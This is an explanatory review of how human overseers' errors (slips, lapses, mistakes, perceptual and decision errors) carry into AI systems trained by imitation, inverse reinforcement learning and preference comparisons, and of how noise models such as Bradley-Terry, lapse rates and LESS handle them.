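# How Different Kinds of Overseer Error Pass into Learned AI Behavior

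## Kinds of human error and the ways machines learn from people

Many AI systems learn their behavior from people. A person might steer a robot arm while a computer records the movements, write sample answers for a chatbot to imitate, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. A programmer might write the tests that mark a system's code as right or wrong. Anyone whose actions or judgments train an AI system is called an overseer. Overseers who perform the task are demonstrators, and those who compare or score the system's outputs are raters. Overseers make errors, which go into the training data. Training removes some of these errors, but others reappear in the finished system, sometimes in a stronger form than any overseer showed.

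How an overseer's error affects an AI system's behavior depends partly on the kind of error and partly on how the system learns. Psychologists and accident investigators have terms for the kinds of error, and machine-learning researchers have terms for the ways systems learn, but the two literatures are largely separate.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Human errors are most commonly divided by what the person meant to do. The psychologist Donald Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined one of the two categories, the slip, as performing an action that the person did not intend. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, to learn how slips happen. In his theory, a skilled person only has to settle the overall intention. Practiced routines then carry out the action with little supervision, each one starting when the situation matches its trigger.

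Norman gives the example of driving to the fish store along a road that is almost the same as the road home. The detour needs its own routine, and if that routine is not active enough at the right corner, the driver arrives home without fish. Norman calls this a capture error: "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." He also collected cases of people typing text into an editor that was waiting for commands, and of people leaving a step out of a familiar sequence, such as putting water in the coffee maker.

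Norman set aside errors of decision and problem solving, where the intention itself is at fault. The British psychologist James Reason put these errors and errors in carrying out an intention into one scheme. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason excludes involuntary actions, which have no prior intention and so do not count as errors. An intended action that does not go as planned is a slip or a lapse. One that goes as planned but misses its goal is a mistake, because the plan was inadequate. Slips are failures in carrying out an action, while lapses are failures of memory or attention, often visible only as something missing. In Reason's medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has slipped, and a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who adjusts a drug for a kidney patient with the wrong formula has made a mistake, and so has a junior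 doctor who does not know that kidney patients need an adjustment at all.

The distinction between the last two cases comes from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, recounts how Rasmussen and a colleague watched experienced electricians look for faults. Much of the time the electricians used practiced skills, such as handling a voltmeter. When skill was not enough, they applied rules they had learned over the years, such as first checking that the device has power. They reasoned from their general knowledge of electronics only when no rule fitted. Errors occur at all three levels. Slips and lapses occur at the skill level. The physician with the wrong formula made a rule-based mistake, and the junior doctor made a knowledge-based one.

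### The aviation scheme

Accident investigators needed categories they could apply to a case file, so Shappell and Wiegmann (2000) developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS). They based it on more than 300 US naval aviation accidents, then refined it with data from other military services and civil aviation. HFACS covers causes ranging from the crew's own acts to the organization's decisions, and it distinguishes three kinds of crew error.

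Skill-based errors are mostly slips and lapses, such as using the wrong control or forgetting a checklist item. Shappell and Wiegmann also include poor technique, meaning handling habits that make trouble more likely. In a decision error, the pilot does what he intended, but the plan does not suit the situation. Perceptual errors arise when the pilot misperceives his situation. A pilot approaching a runway at night over dark, featureless ground tends to feel higher than he is, and some pilots have flown sound aircraft into the terrain as a result. Shappell and Wiegmann count the pilot's response to the illusion as the error, not the illusion itself, because a pilot who trusts his instruments can have the illusion and still land safely.

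These categories do not match Reason's exactly. Reason counts misperception as a slip or lapse, as when a train driver sees a red signal as green because it has always been green at that point. The separate aviation class is more useful for AI training, because an overseer who cannot see what the system did will keep misjudging it, however careful and well informed she is. Decision errors overlap heavily with mistakes, and Shappell and Wiegmann equate two of their three subtypes with Rasmussen's rule-based and knowledge-based mistakes. The two terms are still worth separating, because a mistake comes from a wrong plan, rule or belief that the person will probably bring to the next case, while a decision error comes from weighing correctly perceived information badly.

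The following invented cases give one demonstrator and one rater for each class.

| Kind of error | Demonstrator | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Means to open the robot's gripper and presses the button that closes it | Prefers the left-hand answer and clicks the right-hand one |
| Lapse | Forgets the identity check in a sample customer-service reply | Late in a long session, clicks without reading the second answer |
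| Mistake | Writes a worked example in the belief that a 20% rise and a 20% fall cancel out | Thinks the instructions favor length and marks the longer answer up each time |
| Perceptual error | Misjudges depth on a camera feed and closes the gripper short of the cup | Misreads "0.5 mg" as "5 mg" and rejects a correct dosage |
| Decision error | Sees the oncoming traffic accurately and still pulls out into too small a gap | Reads both answers correctly and lets a confident tone outweigh the better argument |

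HFACS classifies violations, meaning willful disregard of the rules, as unsafe acts but not as errors. Shappell and Wiegmann separate the two because violations have a different origin and lead investigators to look elsewhere. Routine violations, like driving slightly over the speed limit, are habits that the authorities tolerate, so investigators have to look up the chain of authority for whoever is not enforcing the rule. Exceptional violations are isolated acts, out of character for the person, and very hard to predict.

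Some paid raters knowingly ignore their instructions and click at random to finish sooner. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), a literature review and interview study, cites a large body of research on crowdworkers who game their tasks. The practitioners interviewed for the study more often had good-faith errors in mind, which they attributed to fatigue or to shortcuts such as judging a text's sentiment by its keywords. Better training might help an honest rater who uses a bad shortcut, but it does little for one who knows the instructions and ignores them.

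### Four ways of learning from people

In behavior cloning, developers record what a demonstrator does in many situations and train a model to predict the demonstrator's action in each one. A chatbot trained on human-written answers learns this way, one word or part of a word at a time. The procedure doesn't represent what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. If the demonstrator fumbles with a robot's gripper in one recording out of fifty, the fumble counts as one of fifty examples of what to do at that point. If every demonstrator fumbles there, the model learns to fumble too.

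Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same recordings to infer the demonstrator's goal. The algorithm looks for the reward, a score for how good an action or outcome is, that would best explain the demonstrator's behavior. Developers can then train a system to pursue that reward. The system may outperform the demonstrator, because even a driver who sometimes drifts out of the lane shows, over enough miles, that he is trying to stay in it. Since no demonstrator behaves perfectly, the algorithm needs an assumption about how people's behavior departs from the ideal, called a noise model. If that assumption is wrong, the algorithm can infer the wrong reward. Suppose a driver takes a longer route because he doesn't know about a shortcut. An algorithm whose noise model doesn't account for ignorance will infer that he prefers the longer route.

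The third method starts from comparisons. Raters see two outputs for the same request and choose one, which is often far easier than writing a good output themselves. An algorithm then fits a score function to thousands of these choices, giving higher scores to the kinds of output that raters tended to choose. This function, called a learned reward, can score outputs that no rater has seen. It is judged against the true reward, the score that an error-free overseer would give. The algorithm also needs a noise model here, because raters contradict one another and sometimes themselves.

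These last two methods change a system's behavior only when someone trains a model against the reward. The model starts with its existing behavior, called the base policy. It produces outputs, the reward scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. A simpler variant leaves the model unchanged, draws a batch of outputs and keeps the one with the best score. The reward can come from an automatic checker instead of raters, such as a set of software tests, in which case the overseer is whoever wrote the checker. Optimization pressure is how far the process shifts outputs from the base policy toward high reward. Under strong pressure, a small flaw in the reward can matter a great deal, because training reinforces an output that scores well through an overseer's error as much as one that scores well on merit.

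Developers often use these methods in sequence. They may first train a chatbot to imitate human-written answers, then train it on a reward learned from human comparisons, adding automatic checkers for mathematics and code. The same human misconception can therefore enter at more than one stage.

### Slips and mistakes in data labeling

In *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022) applied the psychologists' distinction between mistakes and slips to training data and tested it. They studied people who sort tweets during a natural disaster so that a classifier (a program that assigns items to categories) can learn to do the same. The tweets came from three hurricanes in 2017, and the categories included damage to infrastructure, rescue and donations, and affected individuals. They define a mistake as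 a wrong label from an annotator who has not yet grasped the category, and a slip as a wrong label from one who has grasped it but does not recall it at that moment.

The two definitions lead to different predictions about how the order of tweets affects errors. Pandey and colleagues had crowdworkers label short sequences of about 20 tweets, each containing three tweets about affected individuals. In the sequence meant to provoke slips, two of these came early and the third followed a long gap, so errors should rise at the end as the category fades from memory. In the other sequence, the three were evenly spaced, and errors should fall as workers learn the category. The researchers rotated the three target tweets through all six possible orders so that the difficulty of particular tweets would not decide the result. After they removed people who had taken part more than once, 44 responses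 remained for the first sequence and 38 for the second.

The prediction about slips held. Slip rates at the three positions were 32%, 18% and 48%, and the rise at the end was statistically significant (p = 0.03). Mistake rates did not decline steadily. They were 13%, 25% and 18%, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Pandey and colleagues therefore left the second hypothesis open, noting that they had no information on what the workers knew beforehand.

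The effect is believable, and tiredness explains it poorly, since the third target tweet also came late in the evenly spaced sequence but errors did not jump there. But the samples are small, and the "correct" labels came from an earlier crowd, accepted wherever its confidence score exceeded 65%. The terms are also used differently than in psychology, where forgetting a category is closer to what Reason calls a lapse.

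Pandey and colleagues then simulated the consequences for the classifier. They replaced the human annotator with a program that made more labeling errors the longer it had gone without an example of a category, and they chose tweets for labeling so that no category dominated. The resulting classifier beat those from two standard ways of choosing tweets on data from all three hurricanes. When the simulated annotator never erred, the three methods did about equally well, so the gain came from preventing errors. The test somewhat favors the scheduling method, since the method and the simulated annotator assume the same sort of forgetting.

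Despite these doubts, more instruction in the categories should still reduce mistakes but do little for slips, because an annotator who slips already knows the category. But slips and mistakes produce the same wrong label.

### Causes and statistical patterns

That last difficulty is general. Panko raises it for spreadsheets, where researchers usually have only the finished file and can hardly tell whether its author was following a bad rule or reasoning badly from general knowledge. Bolton (2017) explains in *A task-based taxonomy of erroneous human behavior* that human-factors research has two kinds of taxonomy for this reason. James Reason classifies errors by their cognitive cause, while Erik Hollnagel classifies them by their visible form, such as an omission, a repetition or an unplanned action. A learning algorithm has even less information than an observer using Hollnagel's taxonomy.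 Its input is labels, choices or movements, usually with no record of what the person meant and no correct version to compare them with.

The algorithm therefore responds to the statistical pattern of the errors, and their effect depends largely on whether different people make the same ones. An error is independent if its occurrence in one overseer or item doesn't change the chance of it occurring in others, and shared if many overseers make it in the same direction on the same items. Five raters who each misclick occasionally will nearly always produce a correct majority. But if all five hold the same misconception, the majority will be wrong, and adding fifty raters who share it will only make the wrong answer look more reliable.

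The direction of errors also matters, even for a single rater. A rater who is always generous raises the average score, while one who scores some essays too high and others too low by similar amounts barely changes it. Errors can also correlate with a feature of the output, such as its length, its tone or a particular keyword. The model can then learn that correlation and extend the error to new outputs with the same feature, including ones no human has judged.

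In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) used a simulation to isolate the effect of patterns in a coder's errors. They generated 3,000 items with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate a fallible human coder, trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the items and tested it on the rest. When the coder's errors were random, they had little effect on what the network learned, even when agreement between coders was very low. The network scored higher against the correct labels than against the corrupted ones, because it was often right where the coder was wrong.

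Reidsma and Carletta then made the coder overuse one of the five labels, and the network learned the overuse too. The usual test could hide the damage because the test labels contained the same bias, so the network scored higher for reproducing it. When the real relationship in the data was weak, scores could be spuriously high even where agreement between coders exceeded 0.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many researchers in the field took 0.8 as a guarantee of good data. The simulation is simple, with a single input feature and a network that learned labels directly and never trained against a reward, but its central contrast does not depend on those details.

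*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labeling error into parts that come from the item, the annotator and the moment. In its examples, annotators check factual claims. Two annotators might both answer "unverifiable" to the false claim that a recent study proves coffee cures depression, because the item itself makes that error likely. An annotator without medical knowledge gets a claim about vitamin D and bone fractures wrong every time it comes up. Someone who knows that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is may still get that wrong when tired. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all these components in a real dataset with several annotators per item. They caution that on subjective tasks, such as spotting hate speech, two annotators may disagree without either being wrong.

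The causes of human error match its patterns only loosely, as the psychologists' own evidence shows. Treating slips and lapses as random noise and mistakes as bias is a reasonable first guess. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) comes close to this view when it attributes random, unsystematic disagreement to momentary inattention or fatigue.

When people slip, they tend to fall back on habit. Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are intact pieces of some other, familiar routine, and he holds that under-specified mental processes of any kind default to a frequent, familiar response. A demonstrator who slips will thus tend to do what he usually does in similar situations rather than pick an action at random. If many demonstrators have the same habits, their slips will coincide. For example, British railway studies found that a small number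 of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases in which trains passed a signal at danger. Different drivers were making the same error at the same spot, apparently because those signals were badly placed or hard to see. A confusing button in a rating interface could likewise lead many raters to make the same error.

Mistakes can also differ from person to person. Reason notes that knowledge-based mistakes, which people make when they improvise in a new situation, take a wide variety of forms. If twenty demonstrators each improvise a different wrong solution, there may be no common error for a model to learn. Violations don't follow a single pattern either. A rater who clicks at random out of indifference produces the same data as one who has stopped paying attention, while a rater who always clicks the left-hand answer biases the data toward whatever appears on the left.

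People also catch some of their errors before anyone records them, and they catch some kinds far more often than others. Panko reports a study by Allwood of students who made 327 errors while solving mathematical problems. Six in ten were errors of execution, such as arithmetic mistakes, and the students caught 83% of these unprompted. Skipped steps made up only 9% of the errors, but the students caught none of them, so each kind accounted for 29% of the errors left in the final answers. Overseers who can revise their work probably remove errors from training data in a similarly uneven way. Without an undo button, as in a small laboratory version of Pandey and colleagues' experiment, a slip stays in the data even if the annotator notices it immediately.

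The match may be loosest in automatic checkers. A programmer who types "greater than" when she meant "greater than or equal to" has made an ordinary slip, like those Norman collected. She made it only once, but until someone finds the mistake, the checker will reject every correct answer that falls exactly on the boundary, for every model that trains against it.

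## What the standard noise models assume about errors

An algorithm that fits a reward to raters' choices can't distinguish a misclick from a misjudgment. Its noise model, usually a one-line formula chosen in advance, gives the probability of a wrong answer.

### Random flips

The simplest formula makes every answer equally likely to be wrong. Whatever the rater intends, the database receives the opposite choice with probability ε. If she intends to choose output A over output B with probability p, the database shows A winning with probability

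p′ = (1 − ε) × p + ε × (1 − p)

Assuming the same error rate for every comparison describes slips fairly well, since people press the wrong button about as often on hard comparisons as on easy ones. It doesn't fit poor judgment, because people rarely mistake gibberish for a good answer but often disagree about which of two decent answers is better.

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what random flips do to the data:

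p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε) × (p − ½)

As long as the flip rate ε is below 50%, the factor (1 − 2ε) is positive, so the output that would have won a majority without flips still wins it. Its margin shrinks by a fifth when raters flip 10% of their answers and by three fifths when they flip 30%. Smaller margins take more labels to detect, so for close comparisons an algorithm needs about 1.6 times as many labels at 10% flips as it would without any, 6 times as many at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%. The same arithmetic applies to an automatic checker that reverses its verdicts at random.

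Some papers model errors as random answers instead of flips. A coin toss gives the right answer half the time, so a rater who tosses a coin for 10% of her answers has the same effect as one who flips 5% of them.

### Errors that depend on how close the options are

The Boltzmann model ties the chance of an error to its cost. As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues explain in *LESS is More* (2020), it comes from a theory of choice in mathematical psychology, in which people pick each option with a probability proportional to its desirability. If desirability rises exponentially with reward R, the result is

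P(option) = exp(β × R(option)) / (sum of exp(β × R) over all the options)

β is the rationality coefficient. At zero the person chooses at random, and at large values she picks the best option almost every time. Researchers who simulate people often choose β for convenience. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), for example, uses a value at which about 95% of the simulated answers agree with the true reward.

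With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians developed for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Setting β to 1 gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The probability of each choice depends only on the gap between the two rewards. At a gap of 0, the rater is equally likely to choose either output. The rater chooses the better output 73.1% of the time at a gap of 1, 88.1% at a gap of 2 and 99.3% at a gap of 5. At a gap of 10, the rater should err about once in 22,000 comparisons.

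The Bradley-Terry model describes decision errors, in which a rater takes in both outputs correctly but weighs them slightly wrong. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to it. Every output has a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to each output's value and picks the output with the higher total. The difference between the rater's two biases follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, centered on zero, and is independent from one comparison to the next. Using a normal distribution instead gives the Thurstone model, whose curve is very similar. The Bradley-Terry formula also follows if the randomness lies in each single judgment and not in differences between raters, so a panel of raters with fixed but differing biases can produce the same data as one rater whose judgments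 vary.

In this model, raters' errors are the algorithm's only evidence of how much better one output is than another. A rater who never erred would show which output is better but not by how much. If developers fit the Bradley–Terry model to her choices, the inferred gap keeps growing as labels accumulate, even between outputs of almost equal quality. Sun and colleagues cite a related 2023 warning by Azar and colleagues that some training methods built on the model can overfit when preferences are deterministic. The sizes of learned rewards thus depend on raters making the expected kind of error at the expected rate.

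### Adding a lapse rate

Psychologists who study perception have long had to deal with people who fail very easy trials. They use a curve called the psychometric function, which Shajarisales, Spirtes and Zhang (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying The Annotation Process*, borrow to describe how experts pick examples to label:

Ψ(x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ) × F(x)

Here x is the strength of the signal, and F is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the one in the Bradley–Terry model. The guess rate γ sets the curve's minimum, and λ keeps its maximum below 100%. Shajarisales and colleagues say that a memory lapse or a sneeze might make someone miss a signal she could easily detect. If the task is to say which of two displays contains a faint signal, researchers usually set γ to 50%, because a blind guess is right half the time.

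For a rater choosing between A and B, x is A's reward minus B's. γ is then her error rate when B is much better, and λ is her error rate when A is much better. If she tosses a coin for 10% of her answers, γ and λ are both 5%, because half of those answers are right by luck. Her lapse rate, meaning the share of answers that ignore the options, is 10%.

γ and λ need not be equal. If x measures how much better the left-hand output is, a rater who clicks on the left-hand output whenever her attention fails raises the curve's floor but leaves its ceiling unchanged. The psychometric function can therefore represent a side bias if developers fit γ and λ separately. Developers can also shuffle which output appears on which side, so that the lapses favor each output equally often and act like coin tosses.

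*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes an early and influential system for learning from comparisons that already included a lapse rate. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues fitted a reward with the Bradley–Terry formula but assumed a 10% chance that the contractor answered at random. They reasoned that people err at a constant rate, which does not fall to zero however large the difference between the clips.

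The 10% lapse rate looks like a rough guess. Christiano and colleagues tested several parts of their system by removing them one at a time, but they did not test the lapse rate this way, and the simulated labels in those tests contained no errors. They did compare human labels with error-free simulated ones. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where human labels did better, apparently because the labelers were told to prefer an upright robot. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often matched a set of simulated labels that was 40% smaller. Human error, disagreement between contractors, or the uneven pace at which they worked may explain the shortfall.

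### What unmodeled lapses do to a learned reward

Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model for 90% of their answers and toss a coin for the rest, and developers fit a plain Bradley–Terry model with no lapse rate. At a true gap of 2, the share of correct choices falls from 88.1% to 0.9 × 88.1% + 5% = 84.3%. The fitted gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(84.3 / 15.7), or about 1.7.

| True gap | Correct choices without lapses | Correct choices with 10% coin tosses | Gap the plain model infers |
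|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 94.4% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 95.0% | 2.9 |

The outputs stay in the same order, but large gaps between their scores shrink far more than small ones. No learned gap can exceed ln(95 / 5), about 2.94, because raters choose correctly at most 95% of the time. A catastrophic output may therefore score only slightly worse than a merely bad one.

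Under the plain model, a wrong click on an easy comparison, with a gap of 10, should almost never happen, so even a few are strong evidence that the gap is small. Adding a 10% lapse rate to the formula gives every wrong click a probability of at least 5%, so inattention can account for such clicks even when the gap is large.

The inferred order is reliable only when raters compare the outputs directly. Suppose A is truly 6 points better than C, B is 2.5 points better than M, and M is 2.5 points better than C. A is then 1 point better than B. If raters compare only A with C, B with M and M with C, the plain model infers a gap of about 2.9 for the first pair and 2.0 for each of the others. This puts B 4.0 points above C and A only 2.9, so the worse output gets the higher score. Lapses shrink the single large gap between A and C more than they shrink the two small gaps between B and C combined.

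Errors in one direction can reverse even a direct comparison. Suppose A is better, but a quarter of the time raters choose B regardless of merit, perhaps because B is on the side where inattentive raters click. A's share of wins falls to three quarters of what it was. At a true gap of 0.5, it drops from 62% to 47%, and the model ranks B higher. The same happens at every gap below about 0.69. More labels only strengthen the wrong conclusion, whereas with symmetric flips at a rate below 50%, they would lead to the right one.

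### Simulated raters with known faults

Real raters don't come with a record of their errors, so researchers often test algorithms on simulated raters. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark built from such raters. Each is a short program that computes the true reward of two clips of robot behavior and departs from the error-free choice in one way. The noisy rater follows the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1. Of the others, one makes mistakes at a fixed rate, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, one skips some comparisons, and one declares some comparisons ties.

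Lee and colleagues tested two learning algorithms and found that both often did poorly with the mistaken and the noisy raters, whose labels could be wrong. They published these results as graphs. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) later gave numerical results for most of the raters, using PEBBLE, the stronger algorithm in most of B-Pref's tests. In the table, scores are total rewards for the two walking robots, Walker and Quadruped, and success rates for the two robot-arm tasks.

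| Simulated rater | Setting in B-Pref | Walker | Quadruped | Button Press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | Always picks the clip with more reward | 877 | 620 | 100% | 37% |
| Undecided | Declares a tie if the clips differ by less than a tenth of the robot's current average | 931 | 743 | 100% | 53% |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips earn less than a tenth of that average | 904 | 776 | 100% | 55% |
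| Short-sighted | Multiplies a step's weight by 0.9 for each step that follows it | 763 | 623 | 99.8% | 48% |
| Mistaken, 10% | Flips one answer in ten | 749 | not given | 93% | not given |
| Mistaken, 30% | Flips three answers in ten (tested only in RIME) | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |

Flipping 30% of the labels did by far the most harm, even though Cheng and colleagues allowed twice as many labels at that error rate on the first three tasks and four times as many on Hammer. They also cite B-Pref for the claim that getting 10% of labels wrong can dramatically degrade performance. Their own figures for PEBBLE show a smaller loss, about 15% on Walker and seven percentage points on Button Press.

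Short-sightedness lowered performance by 13% on Walker and had almost no effect on Quadruped or Button Press. The distortion was severe, since the last ten steps of a 50-step clip carried about two thirds of the weight. It probably did little damage because a robot that walks well at the end of a clip has usually walked well throughout. The same fault could be serious on a task where an early action matters most. The smaller differences in the table are not very reliable. For instance, the error-free score on Hammer is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of 45 percentage points.

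The undecided and skipping raters did as well as the error-free one, and sometimes better. Lee and colleagues had noticed this on Quadruped too. A likely reason is that the error-free rater picks a winner even in near-ties, which the Bradley–Terry formula counts as evidence of a real gap, so declaring a tie is more informative.

Lee and colleagues also tried to protect the algorithm by softening the labels, so that a choice of A counted as 95% for A and 5% for B. They described this as following Christiano and colleagues. It helped very little. With 30% of labels flipped, Cheng and colleagues' score on Walker was 425 with softening and 431 without it. Softening resembles the 2017 lapse rate, but the lapse rate changes the predicted choices, so the fit can keep a large gap despite a few wrong clicks, whereas softening changes the labels and so shrinks the gaps further.

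RIME, the method that Cheng and colleagues propose, looks for wrong labels by comparing each label with the current reward model's prediction. It drops labels that disagree too strongly with the prediction and reverses any label whose predicted probability is below one in a thousand. The method also trains the reward model on a stand-in signal before any human labels arrive, so that the first predictions are not arbitrary. With 30% of labels flipped, RIME raised the score on Walker from 431 to 741 and success on Button Press from 22% to 80%. It still needed plenty of data, since the Walker score was only 493 with half as many labels.

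This filter works for random flips because they contradict the pattern in the remaining labels. If most raters shared an error, the error would be part of the pattern, and the filter would tend to discard correct labels from the few raters who did not.

Cheng and colleagues also recruited five students with no background in robotics to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' 100 labels disagreed with a reward that experts had written for the task, yet RIME learned to do several backflips in a row. Random flips can hardly explain that disagreement, because 100 labels randomly flipped at that rate carry only three or four bits of information, the same as three or four error-free answers to yes-or-no questions. The students probably disagreed with the expert reward mainly on close calls, or for good reasons.

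A more recent experiment supports the second explanation. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, labeled 400 movements of a simulated agent by hand, sorting them by the area the agent was heading for. Their labels differed from those of a simulated labeler 30% of the time. They attributed some of the disagreement to randomness on both sides, but more to the simulator's reward, which did not match human judgment, for instance when a path ended just outside a target area. The agent learned similar skills from both sets of labels. A disagreement rate is thus a poor estimate of ε, because it includes errors in the reference as well as the rater's.

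### What the formulas leave out

Flips, Bradley–Terry and the psychometric function all describe errors that scatter around the right answer. The assumptions that Sun and colleagues list show what happens when errors lean one way. In their derivation, each rater's bias is a fresh random draw, and the biases cancel out on average. Suppose instead that raters as a group overvalue some outputs, and write m for the average amount. The probability that A wins becomes

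P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−((R(A) + m(A)) − (R(B) + m(B)))))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with R + m in place of R. With enough data, the algorithm learns R + m, and m can't be detected from the fit. If raters add 0.8 points to the longer of two answers, a longer answer whose true reward is 0.5 points lower will win 57% of the time, and the learned reward will rank it higher.

Sparse data make this more likely to matter. Sun and colleagues compare two uses of the Bradley–Terry model. Public chatbot rankings had 1.7 million comparisons for 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. When developers train a reward model, each answer typically appears in just one comparison, so there are no repeat comparisons to correct a wrong click. The reward model has to average over other answers with similar features, which works for random errors but not for errors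 that correlate with a feature such as length.

The value m can come from a false belief, as when every rater has learned the same wrong rule for adjusting a dose. These raters can answer with complete consistency, so an algorithm that estimates β would score them as highly rational. The value m can also come from facts that nobody saw. If two robot grasps look identical on camera but one has cracked the cup, raters will split evenly between them. Under Bradley–Terry, an even split means the grasps are equally good.

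The formulas also treat each choice as independent of the person's earlier ones. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who takes route A to work four days in a row although route B is shorter. Anyone watching would expect route A on the fifth day. When the reward is known, the Boltzmann model still predicts route B, because it assumes the earlier choices are irrelevant.

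Habits do more harm when the algorithm infers the reward from behavior. Suppose the commuter has only two routes and A is worse by 2 points, so the Boltzmann model gives it a 12% chance on any one day. The chance of him taking A four days in a row would be about one in 5,000, so the algorithm will infer that he prefers A. But if he chose once and then repeated the choice out of habit, the model has counted one error four times, and the evidence for that preference is no stronger than a single 12% event. Raters have habits too, and their attention varies over a session, so a single lapse rate will be too high for some stretches of the data and too low for others. Some methods estimate a separate reliability for each rater or use response times to detect inattention.

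### Models that give errors more structure

Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the Boltzmann formula to whole ways of behaving. A policy π specifies what a person would do in every situation, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Under their model, called the Boltzmann policy distribution, the person follows policy π with probability

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Good policies are still more probable than bad ones, but the person now sticks to one policy. Each action is evidence about which policy she has, so the prediction changes as she acts. After four days of route A, policies that favor route A account for most of the probability.

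They tested the model on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, by predicting each player's next action from everything that player had done so far. In all three kitchens tested, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted no better than chance. The policy version came close to a behavior-cloning model trained on many other human games, although the only human data it learned from was the current game, which lasted under three minutes. One player made the same poor move each time a particular situation came up, and the policy version soon predicted it while the ordinary model kept predicting a better one.

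The result is strong evidence that people's errors have a structure over time, at least in a game with many repeated situations. It is weaker evidence about learning rewards, because Laidlaw and Dragan gave both models the true reward and left it to future work to show that better predictions lead to better inferred rewards. Their model still requires people to be close to optimal most of the time.

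Bobu and colleagues object to a different part of the Boltzmann model, its treatment of similar options. Suppose that two equally good paths lead around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The model gives each a probability of 50%. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand path lowers the left-hand path's probability to 25%, even though the copies give people no obvious reason to choose the left less often.

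They tried this on 77 people recruited online. With one good path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. Other participants saw three good paths on the right, and 41% of them chose the left. Boltzmann predicted 23%. The researchers' own model, LESS, predicted 47.5%. It divides the weight of each path by the number of similar alternatives, so that a cluster of near-copies counts roughly as one option:

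P(path) ∝ exp(R(path)) / (density of similar paths)

The observed share differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, though only 37 people took part in the second condition.

This flaw distorts how much a robot learns from each demonstration. If a person's movement resembles many other good movements, the Boltzmann model gives it a low probability however good it is, so the robot learns too little from it and too much from unusual movements. One mistaken, unusual movement could therefore influence the robot more than several ordinary, correct demonstrations. The problem does not arise when raters choose between two outputs, because neither output can have more near-copies among the options than the other.

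### When a simple model is good enough

The more realistic model, LESS, did not always perform better than the Boltzmann model in Bobu and colleagues' experiments. They had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for instance to keep it away from a laptop, and inferred each person's preferences from a single demonstration. The algorithm compares the demonstration with a random sample of other possible movements, and a good method should produce similar estimates whichever sample it draws. On the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than Boltzmann for samples of up to 100 movements, but there was no significant difference with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, Boltzmann was more consistent. They could not tell whether it was also more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

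The accuracy results were clearer in simulation. Whichever model the simulated demonstrators followed, LESS or Boltzmann, inference with that same model recovered the true reward more often. A more complicated noise model is an improvement only if people err in the way it describes.

Sun and colleagues defend simple models on more general grounds. If developers use a learned reward only to pick the best of several outputs, the reward only has to rank them correctly. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts how often raters will choose each output, which this use doesn't require. To learn the ranking, Sun and colleagues need a much weaker assumption about errors: that raters are right at least half the time, and more often as the true gap in reward between two outputs widens. Under that assumption, a reward that agrees with nearly all the labels will, with high probability, also agree with the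 true order on most pairs. They also replace the Bradley–Terry model with an ordinary classifier that predicts whether an output will win without looking at its opponent. They report that the classifier was an effective and more flexible alternative across more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and six levels of labeling noise.

Some theoretical work goes further and assumes no errors at all. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) proves that its method finds exactly the rewards compatible with a set of human ratings if people sort behavior into grades such as "bad" and "good" without noise. The paper calls this assumption common in theoretical analyses of the field. The method also beat an earlier rating-based method when tested with real people, whose ratings varied a good deal, so a method can still be useful when its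 proof relies on an unrealistic assumption.

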